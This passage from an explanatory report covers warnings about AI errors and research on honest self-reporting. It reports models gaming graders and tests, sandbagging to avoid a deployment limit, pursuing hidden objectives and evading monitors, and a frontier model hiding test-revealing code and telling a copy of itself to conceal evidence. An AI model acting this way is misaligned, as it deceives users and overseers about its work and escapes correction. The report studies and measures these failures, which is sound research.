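| Confidence target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of the model that guesses | Score of the model that abstains |
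|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual grading) | 0 | 73 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 46 | 70 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −8 | 70 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −170 | 70 |

(The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) A developer comparing the two models by their usual scores will prefer the one that gives 27 wrong answers without a warning. Even a penalty of a ninth of a point would make the scores equal.

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". One was SWE-bench, in which a software patch either passes the tests or doesn't, so an agent that reports it could not fix the problem scores the same as one that submits a broken patch.

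A model could still guess and add that it is unsure without losing points on a test that counts right answers. But according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models trained on their ratings learn the same preference.

Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the tests that already dominate leaderboards, because adding a few hallucination tests would not outweigh them. They argue from incentives and do not show by experiment that models trained under the new scoring become more candid. Their proposal also requires a grader who can tell when an answer is wrong, so it suits questions with known answers better than an agent's account of a long task.

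### Rewarding the report separately from the work

Developers can instead reward a model for reporting honestly on its own work, whatever the quality of the work. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version of this, tested on GPT-5 Thinking. After the model has answered, a system message asks for a "confession", in which the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that admits to cheating on a test keeps any reward it got by cheating.

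OpenAI tested the model on datasets designed to provoke cheating, rule-breaking, hallucination and scheming (secretly pursuing goals of its own). On average, the probability that the model broke its instructions and did not confess was 4.4%. The wording suggests that this is a share of all runs. If so, we can't tell how often the model confessed when it misbehaved without knowing how often it misbehaved. It would have failed to confess to about 9% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in half the runs, but 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

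In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge. One prompt asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its real length. The judge became worse at spotting such failures as training went on. The same weak judge scored the confessions, but they still became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

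When confessions failed, the model had usually misunderstood its instructions or failed to detect its mistake. Confession training therefore seems to reduce concealment but do little to help models recognize their mistakes.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) compares a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to list the misbehaviour as a failure, where before it had often said it was unsure. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). The model often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so because the prompt ruled out deployment if it scored above 50%. A user who read such a confession would learn that the answers were wrong but not that the model could have done better.

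### Admitting small mistakes and hidden goals

In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), Li, Phuong and Tan tested whether honesty about small things carries over to larger ones. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The model gave a false answer in half of them, and in all of them it then truthfully said whether its answer was correct.

They then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights although they cost far more, told it to keep the objective secret, and questioned it afterwards. Before the training, the model never admitted to having a hidden objective and disclosed none of the details. After the training, its admissions had an average F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of hidden objectives the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true. The model also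 disclosed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

The training worked mainly when the admissions matched what the model believed. In one variation, Li and colleagues used very hard questions that the model consistently got wrong and trained it to call its wrong answers false. Those admissions were true, but the model had no information that would have led it to make them, and most of the effect on hidden objectives disappeared. When they trained it to defend the wrong answers it believed, much of the effect returned. Training on the correct answer may therefore teach the model to say things it has no grounds for, while training on its own beliefs teaches it to report them, though those reports are only as accurate as the beliefs.

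There are two reasons to read the result cautiously. First, the training made GPT-4.1 less obedient in general. When a system instruction conflicted with a user's, it followed the system instruction 61% of the time, down from 72%. Some of the admissions may therefore have occurred because the model was less likely to follow the order to keep quiet. Second, the objectives came from a prompt, and a goal that a model picked up during training might be harder for it to describe. The trained model still pursued its hidden objectives and evaded a monitor as often as before.

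### Honesty without supervision on the task

Wang and colleagues reasoned that honesty matters most where people can't verify it, so they imposed a stricter condition and used no labelled examples from the situations they tested. The five situations included the harm questions, a version of Claude that followed encrypted instructions and denied having any, and one that pursued a hidden goal. The researchers then trained each model on unrelated examples in which an assistant with deceptive instructions admitted to them.

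The average honesty rate rose from 27% to 52%, and to 65% with a prompt that encouraged honesty. Progress was smallest on the hidden goal, where training alone brought the rate to 36%. The researchers also quoted a model's statements back to it and asked whether they were false. Its scores separated lies from honest statements with an AUROC of 0.82 before any honesty training and 0.88 with the best combination of training and prompt. Models trained to tell particular lies had not learned to defend them when questioned in a different way.

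*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module of separate weights to a language model for reporting on its answers. The module is off while the model answers, so training it can't make the model worse at its ordinary work. It is then switched on, and the model reviews its own answer as an "honest persona".

They tested it on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that others had trained to exploit, and deny exploiting, invented quirks in a reward model's scoring, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate. Because the quirks are fictional, nobody could identify them just by reading the answers.

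| Who reviews the answers | Exploits detected | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the module | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The model with the honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The gap between the last two rows is the best evidence that the persona drew on information inside the model, although Dietz and colleagues acknowledge that it may also have learned some surface cues. They trained each version once and reported results from the best of two to four prompts. Half of the test answers contained exploits. If only 1% did, about 17% of the persona's flags would be correct.

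The persona was very poor at detecting made-up statistics unless its training had covered them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a figure without internally representing it as false. If so, the persona failed because the model held no information about the falsehood for it to reveal.

### What happened with frontier models in 2026

All of these experiments provoked or planted the behaviour they measured, but in 2026 developers and evaluators also reported concealment that nobody had planted. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR notes that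 the wording of tasks and prompts can also affect how often a model cheats.

METR's main measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted the cheating as failure, as it normally does, and over 270 hours when it counted the cheating as success. METR considers neither figure a robust measurement, but the gap shows how badly a person could misjudge a model's reliability without knowing how the model got its results.

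METR also reports that the model concealed misbehaviour. In incidents that OpenAI shared, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR states that the review did not change its conclusions. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system card also acknowledges cheating and fabrication.

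On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, the Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception than the previous one, including cases where it did not accurately disclose its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done".

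The same model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. One would expect this combination if training rewards completed tasks and nothing offsets the reward for claiming completion. But the press reports give no rates and do not describe the tests, so the size and cause of the change are unknown. OpenAI plans to look for the cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

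### How much a trained self-report can bear

Researchers disagree about whether such training would make a model honest or only make its dishonesty harder to see. Barak and colleagues are optimistic because they think telling the truth is usually easier than keeping up a lie. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a hack, so hacking gets more reward on average. Denying the hack in its confession might also fool the judge half the time, but the model can instead show how it cheated, which is easy to verify. The judge doesn't need to know the right answer in advance, so OpenAI could add confessions to all of its reinforcement learning, not just to safety exercises.

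*Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) is a reason for caution, because it found that training a model against a lie detector can make it either more honest or better at evading the detector. Honesty was more likely when the detector caught a large share of lies and the training kept the model close to its original behaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were overt enough for OpenAI to catch. It might become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, since those models could have learned to avoid detection.

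Barak and colleagues' argument depends on how well the judge can check the model's work. Suppose a model has taken a shortcut. If it admits this, the judge confirms the admission with probability q. If it denies it, the judge accepts the denial with probability h. Honesty earns more reward as long as q is greater than h. On a short task, q might be 0.95 and h 0.5. On a task too long to check, q could stay at 0.95 while h rises to 0.9, because the judge would have to find the fault unaided, whereas an admission shows where it is. The advantage of honesty then shrinks from 45 points to 5. If the judge can't confirm the fault even when shown it, as with a poor choice of research method, q falls too and denial may earn more. The case for trained self-reports is therefore strongest for deliberate shortcuts that leave evidence, and weakest for errors of judgement in work that nobody else understands.

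Barak and colleagues acknowledge another limit, that a model might confess honestly about what people ask but not about what they did not think to ask.

### What would count as evidence

Some of the existing evidence may not concern lying at all. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue, and it might instead have come to believe the claim or learned it as a reflex. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving and published by the UK's AI Security Institute, shows that models trained to lie often fail this requirement, which makes earlier lie detection results hard to interpret, whether good or bad. Cooney, Africa and Irving built 13 models whose hidden beliefs they verified. A companion post of the same name covers seven families of existing test models and, for most of them, finds only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs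 they were supposed to be lying about.

A convincing test would therefore need proof that the model has the information it leaves out. It would also need a subject on which the model had no honesty training, as Wang and colleagues required. Their encrypted instructions are a good example because the experimenters have a key that an ordinary overseer would lack.

Evidence from real work is harder to get. A developer could pick finished tasks at random, without giving the model any sign beforehand, and pay experts to check them fully. If 300 audits found no undisclosed faults, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of tasks have an undisclosed fault that experts can find. The developer would have to keep the audited tasks out of training, or the model might learn what audits look for.

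When even experts can't audit a model's work, the best available evidence is how its rate of disclosing faults changes as tasks take longer to check. Researchers could measure that rate on tasks whose results take an expert an hour, a day or a week to check. A steady rate would give some reason to expect the same on harder tasks, while a falling rate would be a warning against relying on the model's reports about them. Some hidden faults also surface later, for instance when software breaks in use, and developers can then look up whether the original report mentioned them.

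## Which warnings do not depend on the AI's judgement of itself?

An AI can't warn users about errors it has no information about, and it may not report all the others. Designers can instead base warnings on the conditions in which the system works, its past results, a different model, or people who check its answers. Each of these sources depends on its own assumptions, and when they don't hold, a warning can fail without any sign.

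### Conditions and track records

The simplest cue appears when something measurable, such as the weather, the state of a sensor or the type of task, falls outside limits people set in advance. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has rules of this kind, but its cars have no driver to warn, so the company takes them off the road instead. In December 2025, it paused its San Francisco service because of a National Weather Service flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*.

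An official warning can come too late. On 20 May 2026 an empty Waymo car stopped in deep water in Atlanta before the weather service had issued any warning or advisory, according to CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that a month earlier, floodwater had swept another empty car into a creek in San Antonio, which led to a recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles. Waymo also acts on forecasts, and on 23 November it paused its San Francisco service ahead of expected storms, a week after several of its cars had stalled there in heavy rain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Acting on a forecast leaves more time, but it also takes cars off streets that stay dry.

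A rule like this can cover conditions that the AI's own software fails to detect. The time, the car's position and its heading determine where the sun is in a camera's view, so a driving system could predict glare without using the image. The rule would give false warnings under cloud and would not warn about dust.

Designers can also set the limit from the system's track record by measuring how often it succeeds in each condition and comparing that with the user's success rate. This requires cases with known outcomes. If the system got 80 of 100 cases right in some condition, its true success rate is probably between 71% and 87% (a 95% confidence interval). If the designer splits those cases evenly among ten narrower conditions, the true rate in a condition with 8 of 10 right could be from 44% to 97%. Narrower conditions describe the user's situation better, but the designer has a less precise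 estimate of the success rate in each.

People can make good use of such records. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) describes a series of studies, with 225 participants in three domains, in which people learned how a model performed on particular subgroups of cases. This helped them correct the model's failures and rely on it where it was more accurate.

The benefit of these warnings depends on whether the user does better than the AI in some conditions. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) describes software that learned rules about when to rely on an AI. Participants studied the rules before starting work. The rules seem to have helped with finding traffic lights in road images, where people and the AI were each right about 79% of the time. They made no difference on MMLU, a general knowledge test, where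 the AI was about 20 percentage points more accurate than people and there was little to gain from overriding it.

### A separate model that predicts failure

A track record gives every case in the same condition the same success rate. To pick out individual errors, a designer can train a separate model to predict when the AI fails. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) does this for YOLOv8, a network that finds objects in images. An image counts as a failure if YOLOv8 misses at least one person in it. The monitor turns YOLOv8's internal activations into one vector and the output of DINO, a general-purpose image model, into another. It accepts the image if the angle between the two vectors is small and rejects it if the angle is large.

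Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor rejected 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 had found everybody. The table shows person recall, the share of people YOLOv8 found in the images.

| Images | Recall, all images | Recall, accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Average of six unfamiliar sets, including weather, cartoons and sketches | 29.1% | 34.2% |

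On ordinary photographs, the monitor more than halved the share of people missed, while detectors of unfamiliar inputs barely changed it (65.1% to 65.5% recall). YOLOv8 still missed 15.5% of the people in the ordinary photographs that the monitor accepted, and about two thirds of the people in the accepted images from the unfamiliar sets. The paper's conclusion states that recall is also 85% on new kinds of image, but its results contradict this.

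The monitor also depends partly on YOLOv8. A classifier that used only DINO's output reached 69.1%, so most of the gain came from combining that output with YOLOv8's internal activations. To use this monitor, a designer needs access to those activations, tens of thousands of labelled photographs, and enough computing power to run a second large network on every image. Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure the delay the second network causes, which would matter in a moving car.

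One language model can monitor another. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained two models with about 70 billion parameters, Llama3 and Qwen2.5, to predict from the question alone whether Llama3 would answer it correctly. Llama3's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen2.5's were right 78.2% of the time, so Llama3 had no advantage in predicting its own errors. The researchers then trained a much smaller model on the right and wrong answers of eight models. Its AUROC was 0.265 higher than that of Llama3's own confidence. The small model also worked for models absent from its training, but it did less well on new sets of questions until the researchers recalibrated it on 5% of the new data. Feng and colleagues found that guard models, which look for unsafe behaviour, also did less well on kinds of failure missing from their training.

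Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, avoid the need for past failures. They give one model's answer to a second model and measure how improbable the second model finds it:

surprise = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p_t)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer and p_t is the probability that the second model gives to token t. Suppose the first model is asked when the United States entered the Second World War and outputs 1942, and the second model gives the answer's two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02. The surprise is 10, whereas it would be 1.1 if both probabilities were 0.9. On MMLU, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. All the models were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

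### When models make the same mistakes

Comparing an AI's answer with a second model's can't reveal an error that both make. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

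Recent models share many errors too. In *FinGREAT* (2026), a test of classifying passages from financial documents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each failed on 35 of 483 passages, and 27 of these were the same. If their errors were independent, they would share about two or three. A cue that appears whenever GPT-6 Astra disagrees with Claude Fable 5.1 would be certain to appear on only 8 of Claude's 35 errors, the ones that GPT-6 Astra got right. It would appear on more if the two models gave different wrong answers to some of the shared 27. It would also appear on 8 passages that Claude got right.

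Whether models give the same wrong answer is therefore as important as whether they fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%). At least one model correctly answered each of 79 graduate-level science questions when there were options to choose from, but every model failed on 10 of them (12.7%) when the models had to write their own answers. Chen counts a question even if the wrong answers differ, in which case a user would still see disagreement. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) counts only unanimous wrong answers, which a panel of four models gave on 6 of 198 science questions and none of 530 maths problems. Two of those six were grading mistakes.

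Chen also proves that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often a whole panel fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two of them. If either exactly one model or all three get each question wrong, they can all fail on a quarter of the questions. With the same correlations, they never all fail if either exactly two models or none get each question wrong. A designer therefore has to measure joint failures directly on questions with known answers.

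Disagreement between models can be a useful warning even when their majority vote is less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Still, at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so all 15 could have agreed on a wrong answer on at most 1.6%. A warning shown whenever any model disagreed would therefore catch at least 89% of the vote's errors, but it would also appear on many questions that the vote got right.

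A second opinion from another AI system may help least in rare and difficult cases. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven AI systems 32 unusual patient cases, and all seven failed the same 11. On one hip X-ray, every system missed the second fracture. The benchmark collects cases that leading models get wrong, so the systems would share failures less often in routine work.

Checkers that work in different ways may share fewer errors. *Theoria* (2026) compared three methods of checking reasoning and found that any two shared 14% to 36% of their combined errors. These figures are rough because only 15 problems produced any errors. Accepting only the cases on which two methods agreed raised precision to 95% or 96%, but covered only 42% to 47% of cases, so people would have to check the rest.

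It is less clear how much better a review by a different model is than a second review by the same model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, planted 150 errors in code and documents. One review by the model that wrote the material and one by another model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. However, two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from that model's greater capability. Song also could not verify some of the records for the original model.

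### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The designer takes n held-out cases with known answers and gives each a score of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the right category. If the designer accepts an error rate of α, the cut-off is the k-th smallest score, where

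k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Suppose the scores for nine cases are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. With an error rate of 20%, k is 8, so the cut-off is the eighth score, 0.70. Each new set therefore includes every category with a probability of at least 0.30. A photograph with a probability of 0.94 for "cat" gets the set {cat}. One with 0.50 for "cat", 0.35 for "dog" and 0.15 for "fox" gets {cat, dog}, and the software can show a cue because the set contains more than one answer.

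The guarantee comes from ranking a new photograph's score among those of the nine held-out ones. If the ten photographs are exchangeable, meaning that they could have come in any order with equal probability, the new score is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set contains the right answer. The guarantee holds even if the network's probabilities are inaccurate, but poor probabilities make the sets larger and less useful.

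The guarantee applies to the average over all cases, not to the cases without a cue. Suppose 600 of 1,000 cases get a single answer and no cue, and that answer is right 85% of the time. The other 400 get larger sets, which contain the right answer 97.5% of the time. The system then covers 510 + 390 = 900 cases and meets a 90% guarantee, although 15% of its single answers are wrong. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that the guarantee doesn't hold for individual categories either, so it can fail when the mix of categories changes. If the sets contain the right answer for 95% of benign cases and 45% of malignant ones, the overall rate is 90% when a tenth of the cases are malignant, but only 70% when half of them are.

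Exchangeability also fails when a system moves to a new setting. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested chronic kidney disease models on patients from a different source. The prediction sets should have contained the right answer 90% of the time but did so only 22% to 25% of the time. Two models gave a single answer for at least 99% of these patients, so a cue that appears when sets are larger would almost never have appeared, even though about three quarters of the answers were wrong. The study recommends using a drop in coverage as an immediate warning that conditions have changed. But an operator can only calculate coverage after learning the patients' true diagnoses, which may take a long time.

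Ordinary tests can detect distribution shift but may not predict how much it reduces coverage. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), they detected a shift in all eight tasks but barely predicted how far coverage would fall (a correlation of 0.19 at most). *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes giving more weight to held-out cases that resemble the new ones. The method does not need answers for the new cases, but it does need enough prompts from the new setting, and severe shifts can produce larger prediction sets.

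### Checking the answers that had no cue

The direct test for silent failures is an audit, in which people check randomly chosen answers that had no cue. If a share p of these answers is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, which is why 300 checks without an error give 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. More generally, the upper limit after n checks without an error is about 3/n. The limit rises with each error found:

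| Errors found in 300 checks | Error rate could be as high as (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 5.6% |

The result holds only for the conditions in which the answers were produced. An audit in good weather does not show how reliable the answers would be in a storm, so a designer who wants the same assurance in five kinds of weather needs 1,500 checks, 300 for each.

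A much smaller audit can still reveal a collapse. In the earlier example of a thousand tasks, about 5% of the unflagged answers were wrong before the storm and 47% once it began. Suppose someone checks five unflagged answers a day and raises the alarm when at least two are wrong. They would have a 2% chance of a false alarm on each day of good weather and a 77% chance of a correct alarm on the first day of the storm.

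An audit also assumes that the auditor can recognise an error. In Shi and colleagues' study, unaided committees were right in only 36.7% of the cases where Sonnet was wrong. If auditors recognised errors at that rate, finding none in 300 checks would show only that the true error rate was below about 2.7%. Measuring the outcome itself, for instance with a biopsy, avoids this problem.

### What the alternatives cost

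| Source of the warning | Labour | Delay | False cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition rule | Little once people have set the limit | None if the measurement arrives in time | One for every case the AI would have got right in that condition |
| Track record | Graded cases in every condition | The record is out of date after any change | As for a condition rule |
| Separate model | Labelled failures, unless it relies on disagreement | Time to run a second model | Cases where the checker is wrong and the AI is right |
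| Conformal prediction | Graded cases, and new ones after a shift | Almost none | More as the model becomes less sure |
| Audit | An expert check of each sampled answer | Until someone completes the checks | None on individual cases, but some false alarms about the system |
| Self-estimate | Graded cases for recalibration | Almost none | Depends on discrimination |

Audits are too slow to protect the user in the current case, but they can show whether the other warnings work. Condition rules are quick and cheap, but they give many unnecessary warnings where the AI is usually right. A self-estimate is as quick as a condition rule and can distinguish between cases in the same condition, which makes it attractive when a separate model would be too slow, too expensive or less capable than the AI it checks.

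A self-estimate may also contain information that no outside model has. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict a language model's errors from either its own hidden states or another model's. On full test sets, the two probes did about equally well, partly because the models were both right or both wrong on 75% to 80% of questions. On questions that only one model got right, probes of a model's own states did about 5% better for factual questions but no better for maths. A plausible reason is that models differ in which facts they have memorised, whereas any model can recognise a hard maths problem. The advantage is small, and the main tests used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

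In Gorbett and Jana's tests, self-estimates also compared better with a checker model's signals on trivia questions than on MMLU. A Llama model's own uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.885 on trivia, slightly better than either signal from a Qwen model of similar size (0.875 at best). The Llama model had 8 billion parameters. With a Mistral model as the checker, however, the better signal reached 0.922.

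An AI system's estimate of its own reliability is sometimes the best available warning signal only because no other has been installed. For example, a car with only cameras has to rely on its software to detect that blowing dust is obscuring its view. A weather service is unlikely to report the dust in time to warn the driver, and a second vision model that reads the same camera images would lack the same information. Radar could detect a vehicle that the cameras miss, and the mismatch between the two sensors could trigger a cue without any estimate of how reliable the driving software is.
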